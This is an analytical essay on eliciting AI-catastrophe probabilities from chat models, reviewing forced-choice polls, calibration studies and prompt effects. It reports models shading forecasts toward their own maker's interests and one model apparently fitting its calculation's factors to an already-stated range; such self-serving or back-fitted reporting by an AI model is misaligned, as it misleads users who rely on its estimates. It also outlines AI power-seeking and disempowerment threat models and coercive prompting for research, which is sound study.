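Models might be right to hedge, whatever makes them do it. The fullest published case against giving numbers is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024). They argue that forecasts of extinction from AI have no reference class (a set of similar past cases), such as the past crashes an insurer counts to estimate the risk of a car crash. They also argue that there is no theory from which to derive a probability, whereas astronomers can calculate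 an asteroid's orbit. That leaves subjective judgment, which they consider too weak a basis for policy.

Estimates of the risk depend heavily on the choice of reference class, and no data settle which class is right. Comparing AI with earlier technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, makes the risk look tiny, while comparing it with cases in which a more capable species spread into the territory of a less capable one makes the risk look large.

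A good record on other questions is limited evidence that a forecaster can estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. A common way to score forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to a thousand dangers that each have a true probability of 0.01%. The estimates are a hundred times too high, but the exaggeration adds only about 0.0001 to the average penalty per question. By comparison, a 30% forecast of an ordinary event gets a penalty of 0.09 when the event doesn't happen, even if 30% was the right probability. A forecaster, or a model, can therefore have an excellent overall score and still be very wrong about rare events.

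People who favor answering can reply that a missing track record undermines every estimate, including the low ones. "Very unlikely" needs support as much as "10%" does, and a government that ignores the risk is acting as if the probability were small. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments owe citizens a justification for restricting what they may do, so the burden falls on whoever wants to use the number to restrict them. That principle is reasonable for legislation, but it is a much weaker objection to a chatbot answering a curious person's question.

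A second reason to decline is false precision. "8.3%" suggests a measurement that nobody made, but rounding the number solves this problem. OpenAI has a rule for uncertain quantities, and its example is the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age. Under that rule, "over 100" and "100-150" are good answers, and "127" is a violation. By the same standard, "somewhere around 5% to 20%" would be a good answer about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe.

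Rounding doesn't answer a more basic form of the objection. People are used to percentages from weather forecasts and medical trials, which rest on thousands of cases, so even a round "10%" looks better supported than it is. A model can warn the user about this, but the warning is lost once someone copies the figure into a headline.

The third reason, which Askell and colleagues point out, is that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them toward its own views could have an outsized effect on society. If each person moves their estimate halfway toward the model's, the average estimate contains half of the model's error, and asking more people won't cancel it because they all share it. Switching to another chatbot would offer little protection, because the models in Kauk's sample agreed closely with one another.

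Withholding an estimate can also influence people's views. The answer "experts disagree" reaches the same millions of people, and some of them will take it to mean that the risk is too speculative to worry about. Rather than telling Claude to keep quiet, Askell and colleagues want it to share views in ways that help people weigh the evidence. Here, that would mean giving the reasons along with the number.

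### What a number is good for

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, now one of the constitution's two lead authors, argued in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) for stating the risk in numbers, because vague words hide disagreement. Two people can both call the risk "significant" without noticing that one means 1% and the other means 50%.

In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to describe a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who had led the work, later asked them what odds they'd had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. According to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology, analysts and many climate scientists are still reluctant to be explicit, even though vague forecasts have led people to think climate scientists were more confident than they meant to sound. The article also argues that forecasters'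 confidence can't be checked against experience unless they state it explicitly. Nobody could check a forecast of extinction this way, but they could check a model's forecasts of the steps leading to it.

A numerical estimate can be more informative when its author explains how they reached it. Carlsmith, for example, estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2070 by multiplying six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

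| Step | Carlsmith's probability | First five steps 10 points lower | First five steps 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building powerful AI agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned but attractive ones | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some deployed agents seek power in high-impact ways | 65% | 55% | 75% |
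| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Product | 5.1% | 1.8% | 12.0% |

This table supports arguments both for and against giving numbers. Modest changes to the inputs, well within what reasonable people might dispute, move the result by a factor of nearly seven, which is a reason to distrust it. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. But the table also helps two people find where they disagree, which a statement like "It's a serious risk" doesn't do. If they differ only on the third step, they can argue about alignment and leave the rest alone.

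The usual hedge also leaves out how much experts disagree, which can be summarized in numbers. "Experts disagree" would be equally true if their estimates ran from 0.1% to 1% or from 5% to 90%. In the AI Impacts survey, the median was 5% and 47% of respondents gave 10% or more. A chatbot that reports those figures tells the user far more while staying neutral, and it follows OpenAI's guidance on presenting several perspectives and Anthropic's on balance. OpenAI's rule against percentages doesn't prohibit this, because it concerns the assistant's own uncertainty. Leaving the figures out, as ChatGPT did when Cribb asked how likely extinction was, is hard to defend on any of the grounds above.

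The last argument for numbers is that decisions need them. That is partly right. Suppose that a precaution costs C and would remove a tenth of the risk, whatever the risk is. If the catastrophe would cost L and its probability is p, the precaution is worth buying when

0.1 × p × L > C, or p > 10 × C / L

If a society counts the catastrophe as 10,000 times worse than the cost of the precaution, the threshold is 0.1%. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% should then both take the precaution, despite their disagreement. If the catastrophe is only 100 times worse than the cost, the threshold is 10%, and the surveyed researchers would split almost evenly. The decision therefore depends on which side of the threshold the probability falls on, and sometimes a very rough range is enough to tell. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation of policies that make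 sense across a wide range of estimates.

### Imprecise credences

Some philosophers think weak evidence justifies an imprecise credence rather than a single probability. An imprecise credence is a set of probabilities, often an interval such as 1% to 20%. A person with this credence regards every value in the interval as compatible with the evidence and favors none of them, so they aren't hiding a best guess when they decline to give a single number.

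An imprecise credence differs from the interval that Kauk's prompt requested. A model that is 90% confident that "the probability" lies between two bounds has, in effect, spread its confidence over the possible values, and averaging them, weighted by that confidence, gives one precise credence. An imprecise credence has no such average because it assigns no weights to the values in its range.

Imprecise credences still respond to evidence. Bayes' rule applies to each probability in the set, multiplying its odds by the strength of the evidence. Suppose a discovery is three times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't. An interval of 1% to 20% then becomes about 3% to 43%. The odds at the top are still about 25 times the odds at the bottom, because multiplying all the odds by the same factor doesn't remove the disagreement between them.

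Taken literally, "nobody knows" how likely an AI catastrophe is means that the probability could be anything between 0 and 1. Evidence that multiplies the odds by three, or by three million, leaves this interval unchanged. Someone who holds this view could watch AI systems seize a power grid and learn nothing about the risk. To learn from evidence, they would have to start by ruling out some probabilities.

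Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) raises a different objection. It considers someone who is offered two bets on an uncertain statement, one straight after the other. Bet A wins $15 if the statement is false and loses $10 if it is true. Bet B wins $15 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. With a precise credence p, bet A looks worth taking when p is below 60%, and bet B when p is above 40%, so such a person always takes at least one. Someone whose interval runs from 10% to 80% can regard each bet as optional and turn both down, missing the certain $5. Defenders of imprecise credences reply that a sensible person would consider the two bets together. That answers the objection in this case, but it requires a rule for choosing with intervals, and they haven't agreed on one.

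The middle position is still attractive for a chatbot because it leads to a reply that is easy to write: "It's probably somewhere between 1% and 20%, and I don't think the evidence narrows it further. In the largest survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was 5%." This reply is no more precise than the evidence supports, but it rules out enough to be useful. It also gives the user something to disagree with, unlike "nobody knows."

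## What does a forced choice measure?

A forced choice makes a model pick one of the listed options, so it can't answer "somewhere between 1% and 20%" as it could in free text. Four formats are common. The last column of this table applies only if the answer reflects a credence at all.

| Format | Example | What an answer would tell us |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Will AI cause human extinction? | "No": the credence is probably below 50% |
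| Agreement scale | "AI will cause human extinction": strongly disagree, disagree, agree, strongly agree | "Disagree": probably below 50%, but "strongly" has no fixed meaning as a number |
| Probability bands | Under 1%, 1–10%, 11–25% and so on | "1–10%": the credence lies in that band |
| Pairwise comparison | Which is more likely to cause human extinction, AI or nuclear war? | "AI": AI ranks above nuclear war, by an unknown margin |

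The nine "No" votes in Opper's yes-or-no poll are therefore compatible with a credence of either 0.1% or 40%. Any of these formats can also include a middle category, such as "neutral", or an option to decline.

### Forcing models through a political test

The best-known evidence that forcing a choice matters comes from research on models' political views. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements with a four-point agreement scale and no neutral option. Ten of the 12 studies had used prompts meant to make the model pick an answer. Röttger and colleagues gave the test to ten models, first without such prompts.

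When the prompt listed the options but didn't insist on one, every model gave many invalid answers. Even the most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, chose an option for only 76% of the statements, and three of the four GPT models never did. The researchers read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95%, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63% it argued both sides. Only 6% were refusals, so forcing a choice mostly removed hedging.

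The researchers then increased the pressure in four steps, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The two GPT-3.5 models then gave valid answers at least 81% of the time, while the two GPT-4 models still gave almost none. The Llama 2 models obeyed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the threats began. So which models received a political score depended on how the researchers tried to force an answer.

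Two of the most compliant models then answered ten rewordings of the same request, such as "view" instead of "opinion". GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 14. When the models were asked to write something like a blog post instead, GPT-3.5's majority answer switched from "agree" to "disagree" on 19 statements and Mistral's on 23, and no answer switched the other way. The blog prompts also demanded a clear stance, so this comparison shows the effect of the multiple-choice format, not of forcing a stance.

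These are old models, and current ones usually comply. But an exception from 2026 shows that compliance can also depend on the interface and system prompt. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 dilemmas with two options and asked for a single letter. Opus refused 74 of 720 times when used directly through Anthropic's API, sometimes on the grounds that one letter would distort a judgment that depends on the situation. It never refused through Anthropic's subscription command-line client, or through the API with a system prompt of the kind used for AI agents.

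### Offering a way out

An option to abstain can change the result completely. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) re-examined an earlier finding, based on forced choices, that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. They had GPT-4o compare lives from 11 countries in pairs. Some countries ranked above others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but when a five-point scale added the option "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair. The four-point ranking might still reflect a slight preference, but it is hard to call that a deeply held value when it disappears once the model can abstain.

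*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when 24 models compared abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy. When the options included "Equal Preference" and "Depends", the models chose one of those between 48% and 100% of the time. The comparisons in which a model took a side were more informative than forced ones. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between its ranking of values and its forced choices in concrete dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the researchers allowed neutral answers in the comparisons and then dropped them. When models could also abstain in the dilemmas, they made so few decisive choices that the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

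In the tests of social bias in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), however, adding a "Skip" option to "Yes" and "No" rarely moved models' preferences by more than five percentage points. When the models chose "Yes" or "No" instead of skipping, they split between the two much as they had when they couldn't skip.

How much an abstention option matters therefore depends partly on how the researcher counts abstentions. Suppose a model gives 10 "agree", 5 "disagree" and 85 "skip" answers, and that without "skip" it would split in the same two-to-one ratio, 67 to 33. A researcher who drops the skips finds no difference, since two thirds agree either way. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, use a measure that keeps neutral answers in the denominator:

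(agree − disagree) / (agree + disagree + neutral)

If skips count as neutral, this gives 0.05 with the option to skip and 0.34 without it. The model looks almost impartial in the first case and clearly partisan in the second.

A middle category is also a poor substitute for an option to decline. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, draw on research with human respondents to argue that middle categories add ambiguity, since "maybe" needn't mean neutral. When they classified models' free-text replies to 105 political statements, they counted "prefer not to answer" separately, and 93% of ChatGPT 3.5's replies fell into that category. The problem is worse with probabilities because the middle of a scale from 0% to 100% is 50%, so a model that chose it to avoid the question would be recorded as giving extinction a 50% chance.

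### Neutral when answering, decisive when judging

When a model is allowed to stay neutral, whether it does depends on the task. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models in three roles, using questions on which people disagree. In the first role, a model answered the question and could call it debatable. In the second, it judged two short arguments, one for each side, and could declare a tie. In the third, it judged a debate between two copies of itself and could also declare a tie. The table shows how often the models stayed neutral on 84 unsolved questions, such as whether parallel universes exist. Of the topics tested, these are probably the most similar to a question about extinction.

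| Model | Answering | Judging two arguments | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 2% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87% | 0% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 0% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 11% | 42% |

Radharapu and colleagues go beyond their results when they suggest that training for balanced answers may create only "a facade of neutrality". The judges were told to consider helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and a judge can find one argument about parallel universes better than another without knowing whether parallel universes exist. In a side experiment that fits this reading, GPT-4o scored the two sides' arguments separately and gave them equal scores on 18% of the unsolved questions. When each "argument" was a single word, such as "yes" or "no", that rose to 67%, because GPT-4o gave both low marks for brevity. A model that picks the case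 for AI extinction as the winner of a debate may therefore be judging only how well the case is written.

The researchers also had GPT-4o answer the questions without a neutral option on the list. Its neutral answers on the unsolved questions fell from 80% to 31%, although nothing in the prompt forbade them. So listing a neutral option makes neutral answers more common, and neither version of the prompt is obviously the correct one.

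### Order, labels and the number of options

Some models pick a letter regardless of what it stands for. Researchers usually correct for this by asking each question in both orders and averaging the results, but averaging can hide the problem. On one of the dilemmas from Won and colleagues, Opus answered "B" in all 20 runs with the options in one order and in all 20 with them swapped. Each option therefore averages exactly 50%, the same result a perfectly balanced model would produce. On a yes-or-no question about extinction, this behavior would look like maximum uncertainty.

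Through the command-line client, Opus favored the same letter in both orders of the options on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, or 61%. An indifferent model would do so on about 34% by chance. With reasoning enabled on the direct interface, the share fell to 22%. Won and colleagues recommend reporting this share next to any average.

Longer lists have order effects too. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the response scale moved models' average answers by about a fifth of the scale, toward options later in the list. The number of options also matters. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), models scored texts on scales with 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, and switching from one length to another moved 18% of the texts into a different category.

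Models seem to lean toward "no" on yes-or-no questions, whereas people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that rephrasing a neutral A-or-B question as a yes-or-no question in English raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models also opposed value statements more often in a yes-or-no format than on a continuous scale. This bias could account for some of the "No" answers on extinction.

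Survey researchers know a good deal about correcting for such effects in people, but their corrections may not work for models. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models and found that they generally didn't reproduce human response biases, and that they reacted to changes that don't significantly affect people's answers. There is also no agreed correction for models. The studies reviewed in *GYROval* (2026) reach different conclusions about which way forced choice distorts answers, and one found models fairly consistent across multiple-choice and open formats, so researchers have to test the particular question they are using. *QSTN* (2025) describes software that automates the obvious checks: reversing the options, removing "Don't know", and adding or removing a middle category.

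### Two polls on doom

Two small polls by Opper show how the answer options can affect a probability estimate. In one, *Total human annihilation in next 100 years*, six models estimated the chance of human annihilation from any cause by choosing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Four chose 25% and two chose 0%, and Opper's summary refers to "a sobering 25% risk of extinction".

Any of the four could have picked 25% without that being its estimate. Grok 4.1 Fast cited the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of about 17% for an existential catastrophe this century and survey medians of 5–10%, then explained that 25% was the closest option. Ord's 17% is 8 points from 25% and 17 points from 0%. A model that always picks the nearest option switches from 0% to 25% at 12.5%, so it would answer 0% if its estimate were 12% and 25% if its estimate were 13%.

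| Underlying estimate | Options 25 points apart | Options 20 points apart | Options 10 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 12% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| 13% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| 17% | 25% | 20% | 20% |

Kauk's median of 10% would have become a vote for 0%.

The models didn't all round this way. Sonar Pro cited expert estimates of up to 10–19% and still chose 0%. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 ruled out 0% because they took it to deny any risk, and ruled out 50% as too pessimistic. By that reasoning, anyone with a low but nonzero estimate, even 1%, would have to choose 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose 0%, which it took to mean "at or very near 0%". Two models with the same estimate could therefore choose different options just because they read "0%" differently.

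In the second poll, Opper's *What is your p(doom)*, three models chose 26–50% and two chose 1–10%, as mentioned earlier. Its eight unequal bands avoid the problem with 0%, but they are still coarse. The average would be 16% if each model's estimate lay at the bottom of its band and 34% if each lay at the top. GPT-5 called its choice of 26–50% "E", although that band is fourth on the published list. It would be fifth if the list ran from highest to lowest, so the models may have seen the options in a different order.

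The two results aren't directly comparable. The first question covers every cause of extinction but only the next 100 years, while the second covers only superintelligent AI, has no deadline, and includes permanent disempowerment. Grok voted for 25% in the first poll and 1–10% in the second. A model could cast both votes by adopting the figures Grok cited from Ord, which attribute about 10 percentage points of the 17% to AI.

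Each model also voted only once. One changed vote could have tied the first poll and reversed the majority in the second. Kauk's repeated runs showed how much a model's replies can vary, so neither majority is strong evidence.

### Getting a number from comparisons

A single forced choice shows which option the model ranked highest when it wasn't allowed to abstain. A series of choices can turn rankings into a probability. The classic way to do this with people is to offer them bets. Someone who will pay up to $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow has a credence in rain of about 30%.

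Bets that pay out on extinction don't reveal how likely people think it is, because nobody would be left to collect. Suppose a person must choose between $100 if AI causes human extinction and $100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, where one ball in 100 is red. They should choose the urn whether their credence in extinction is 0.1% or 90%, since the other prize is worthless. An optimist could pay a pessimist now and ask for repayment with interest if humanity survives, but then the terms also depend on interest rates and trust. A chat model also has no use for the money.

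The researcher can remove the prize by asking, "Which is more likely, that AI causes human extinction, or that a ball drawn at random from an urn with k red balls in 100 is red?" The researcher starts with k at 50 and halves the remaining range of probabilities after each answer. The sequence below is for a hypothetical model that answers as if its credence were 13.4%.

| Red balls in 100 | Model's answer | Credence must lie between |
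|---|---|---|
| 50 | Red ball | 0% and 50% |
| 25 | Red ball | 0% and 25% |
| 12 | Extinction | 12% and 25% |
| 18 | Red ball | 12% and 18% |
| 15 | Red ball | 12% and 15% |
| 13 | Extinction | 13% and 15% |
| 14 | Red ball | 13% and 14% |

Seven questions give a result to about the nearest percentage point, because halving the range seven times narrows it to one of 128 intervals. For smaller risks, the urn can hold 10,000 balls, and 14 questions then narrow the answer to a hundredth of a percentage point. The model never has to write a probability, and the result isn't limited to a list of round numbers.

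Halving never rechecks an earlier answer. If the model mistakenly picks extinction when k is 50, the search will end above 50% even if its remaining answers are sensible. A safer method is to repeat each comparison many times and find the value of k at which the model picks extinction half the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a suitable routine, which presents each pair in both orders, with randomly chosen letters as labels and in several wordings, and discards any reply that doesn't name an option.

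This design also detects a model that picks an answer by its letter, regardless of content. Such a model would choose extinction half the time at every value of k, even when 99 of the 100 balls are red. A model that responds to the content should choose extinction less often as k rises.

Nobody appears to have published results from this method for an AI catastrophe, and it may not improve on asking directly. In *Always Tell Me The Odds* (2025), probabilities calculated from pairwise comparisons were no more accurate than those obtained by asking directly. The paper partly attributes this to the difficulty of comparing unrelated passages, and human extinction and a draw from an urn are also unrelated. A model that reasons before it answers may also settle on "about 10%" first and then compare that with k, in which case the method only recovers the number the model would have given anyway.

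Unknown odds might also distort the comparison. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes a version of a well-known puzzle in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever color wins. If their bets reflected their credences, they would have to give red and black each a chance below 50% in the second urn, which is impossible because the two must add up to 100%. Likelihood comparisons involve no prize, but a model trained on human writing might still favor the urn with known odds, and the procedure would then understate its credence in extinction. A researcher can check by running the procedure again for "AI does not cause human extinction". If the results are 9% and 85%, the missing 6 points are a sign of this bias.

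A model with an imprecise credence of 1% to 20% has no ranking to report when k is between 1 and 20. The forced format makes it choose anyway, and the procedure converts those arbitrary choices into a figure such as 13%. If the model could also answer "I can't rank these", the values of k at which it did so would show the interval, provided that it didn't give that answer for every k.

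## What does a stated probability measure?

Getting a percentage from urn comparisons takes at least seven questions. A researcher can instead ask the model for a percentage in a single question. The answer is a stated probability, which technical papers usually call a verbalized probability or verbalized confidence. Asking directly works with any chat model because it requires only the model's reply.

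### Five kinds of prompt

Researchers phrase the request in about five ways, and they often combine them. The examples in this table are invented.

| Prompt | What it does |
|---|---|
| "What's your best guess?" | Invites an answer despite the uncertainty |
| "Reply only with a number between 0 and 1." | Rules out an answer in words |
| "Give a range that you're 90% confident contains the probability." | Asks how firm the estimate is |
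| "List the steps that lead to extinction, give each a probability and multiply them." | Requests a visible calculation |
| "You are a leading AI safety researcher. What is your P(doom)?" | Gives the model a role to answer from |

Kauk's prompt, which combined several of these requests, told the models to use as many decimal places as they needed, so the format didn't push them toward round numbers such as 10%.

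A "best guess" at the risk of catastrophe can mean either the most likely value or the probability-weighted average. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that advanced AI will be easy to control, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 1%, and a 40% chance that it will be hard to control, in which case the risk is 30%. The most likely value for the risk is 1%, but this person's credence in catastrophe is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 30%, or 12.6%. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that human experts tend to report the most likely value. A model trained on human writing may do the same.

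If a forecaster gives 90% intervals for the populations of a hundred cities, about ninety should contain the true figure. An interval around a probability of extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction either happens or doesn't, and neither outcome reveals a "true probability" to compare with the interval.

### How well calibrated are stated probabilities?

Much of the research on stated confidence concerns how sure a model is that its own answer is right. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, credits the idea to a 2022 publication by Stephanie Lin and colleagues. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that assistants' stated confidence could be better calibrated than their token probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) adds that stated confidence is still too high when the prompt simply asks for it. In a 2024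 conference paper, Miao Xiong and colleagues also found frequent overconfidence, though less in more capable models.

Results from 2026 vary widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and the probability that it was right. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% each time scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

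A model can also be badly wrong about what it will achieve. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open mathematical problems to which it assigned at least a 50% chance of success. The researchers removed unsuitable entries, leaving 87 problems with an average stated chance of 61.7%. The model solved nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

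The model was much better at ranking the problems than at estimating its chances of solving them. It solved 2 of the 42 problems to which it had given a 50–59% chance, and 3 of the 8 at 80–89%. The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because the model chose the problems. If its estimates contain random errors, a list of everything above 50% will include many problems whose chances it overestimated and leave out those it underestimated.

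Forecasts of world events are closer to the extinction question, and AI systems have quickly become better at them. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave GPT-4.5 a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records (lower scores are better). It projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment has a stake in this because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in fall 2026.

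Ordinary chat models may do worse than these systems. The leading system on ForecastBench breaks a question into parts, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. By contrast, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading models were overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Most of the models did worse than a forecaster who always gives the base rate, the share of such questions that resolve "yes".

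### Why this may not carry over to extinction

Forecasting benchmarks use questions whose answers become known, often within weeks. Many are about quantities with long records, such as prices or economic statistics, so a model can start from the historical rate and adjust it. Its developers can also see where its forecasts went wrong and train it to do better. A model estimating the chance of human extinction has no historical rate to start from, and its developers have no outcomes to check its estimates against.

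*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues more broadly that training on text shows a model how people talk about confidence but not how reliable that confidence is. That claim is too broad, since some models now forecast as well as the best human forecasters. But the paper also cites evidence that models' self-assessment gets worse on questions unlike those they trained on, and questions about extinction are an extreme case.

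*ConfidenceBench* includes questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Models tended to state 25%, which is sensible when there are four options and no information. The extinction question has no such default, because ignorance about AI doesn't make the two outcomes equally likely.

Researchers also can't correct an estimate of extinction risk by using an error measured on another task. The mathematics model overstated its chances about sixfold, but an error about one's own mathematical ability doesn't show how far off an extinction estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low. That error therefore doesn't justify dividing Kauk's median of 10% by six to get 1.7%.

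### Where could the number come from?

If calibration can't be checked, researchers can still investigate what produces the number. There are at least four possibilities, and each suggests an experiment.

| The number may reflect | Test | Result that would support this |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of published estimates | Ask about a variant for which nobody has published a figure | The model gives the familiar figure anyway |
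| A calculation in the reply | Change one factor in the calculation and let the model finish the reply | The final number changes to match |
| The prompt's framing | Change a detail that has no bearing on the question | The number moves |
| A stable disposition | Ask in other words, in other languages and after unrelated conversations | The number stays about the same |

These possibilities overlap, since a model that reliably recalls "10%" also has a stable disposition to say it. Kauk tested stability only by repeating one English prompt, and suggests varying the wording, language and context to see how stable the models' answers are.

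Models visibly recall other people's views in some replies. In March 2024, for example, Claude Sonnet based an estimate of 30–50% on the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, and others in the field. In Opper's open poll, which told models not to parrot anyone's estimate, Grok 4 cited the 2023 AI Impacts survey as reporting a median of 10% and settled on "roughly 10%". The survey's median was 5% for the general wording and 10% for the wording about humans' inability to control AI. So a model can recall a figure for the wrong question and still give a plausible answer. The match doesn't prove that Grok's estimate came from the survey, because a model can also cite a source for a number it would have given anyway.

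To test for recall, a researcher could ask a model how likely AI is to cause extinction at any time, under any policy, and then how likely it is to do so between 2060 and 2080 if governments ban the training of larger models in 2030. The second probability should be lower. If the model gives "5–10%" for both, it is probably repeating a familiar range. Kauk proposes a more direct test, withholding published estimates from training to see whether the model's estimates persist. This would be expensive, and for most leading models only the developer could do it.

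### The calculation that reached 33.6%

In another conversation from March 2024, a user asked Claude Opus how likely a future superintelligence was to harm humanity if priorities didn't change radically. Opus answered 30–40%, and gave the same range when the user regenerated the reply. The user then asked it to calculate a precise number within that range. Opus multiplied three probabilities: 0.8 that superintelligence is developed, 0.6 that it causes harm if precautions are insufficient, and 0.7 that precautions are insufficient. The product is 33.6%.

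When the user asked whether the factors were "somewhat vibes based", Opus agreed and revised two of them. The first two rows of this table are Opus's own figures, and the others show what different changes would have produced.

| Version | Developed | Precautions insufficient | Harm if insufficient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus's first calculation | 80% | 70% | 60% | 33.6% |
| Opus's revision | 95% | 60% | 60% | 34.2% |
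| Only the chance of development revised | 95% | 70% | 60% | 39.9% |
| Only the chance of insufficient precautions revised | 80% | 60% | 60% | 28.8% |
| All three 10 points lower | 70% | 60% | 50% | 21.0% |
| All three 10 points higher | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50.4% |

Opus raised one factor by 15 points and lowered another by 10, but the product moved by only 0.6 points and stayed in the range Opus had given before it calculated anything. This could be a coincidence, but it would also be expected if Opus had chosen the factors to fit the range. The user's request encouraged such fitting by specifying where the result should fall.

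The calculation also assumes that superintelligence does no harm if precautions are sufficient. If the chance of harm in that case were 10%, the total would be 0.8 × (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1), or 36%. And "harm" covers far more than extinction, so 33.6% isn't a P(doom) in the usual sense.

A model can also calculate the probability of something narrower than what it was asked about. In Opper's poll, Nemotron 3 Ultra multiplied an 80% chance of human-level AI by 2035, a 70% chance of superintelligence within five years after that, and a 45% chance of doom given superintelligence. It reported the product, about 25%, as its central estimate of P(doom). But those factors cover only futures in which superintelligence arrives by 2040, so a catastrophe caused by superintelligence that arrives in 2045 adds nothing to the 25%.

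In a better design, the researcher asks for each factor in a separate conversation, without mentioning a total, and then multiplies the answers. This way, the model can't adjust the factors to reach a number it has already written. If the product is far from the model's direct answer, at least one of the two is unreliable.

### When the question mentions the model's maker

Details of a prompt that shouldn't matter can change the number a model gives. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) had 11 models predict salaries, changing only the job title from an ordinary one to a matched AI-related one. The AI title raised the predicted salary by about 10%, although the real AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than their matched counterparts.

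*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to forecasts about AI. The paper uses the term for cases in which a model's own values influence its answer against the user's wishes. In its AI Bubble test, a user says they are thinking of investing in a named AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop within five years. In AGI Tweet, the user shares a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus that tags an AI company, then asks how likely it is that large language models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), at any company, by about 2035.

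The researchers put each of six company names into three wordings of each question and collected 1,000 answers per model for every combination. The table shows how many percentage points the average answer moved when the prompt named the model's own maker instead of another company. A lower answer is more favorable to the company in AI Bubble, while a higher answer is more favorable in AGI Tweet.

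| Model | AI Bubble | AGI Tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −6.5 | +3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.2 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.3 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.2 | −3.9 |

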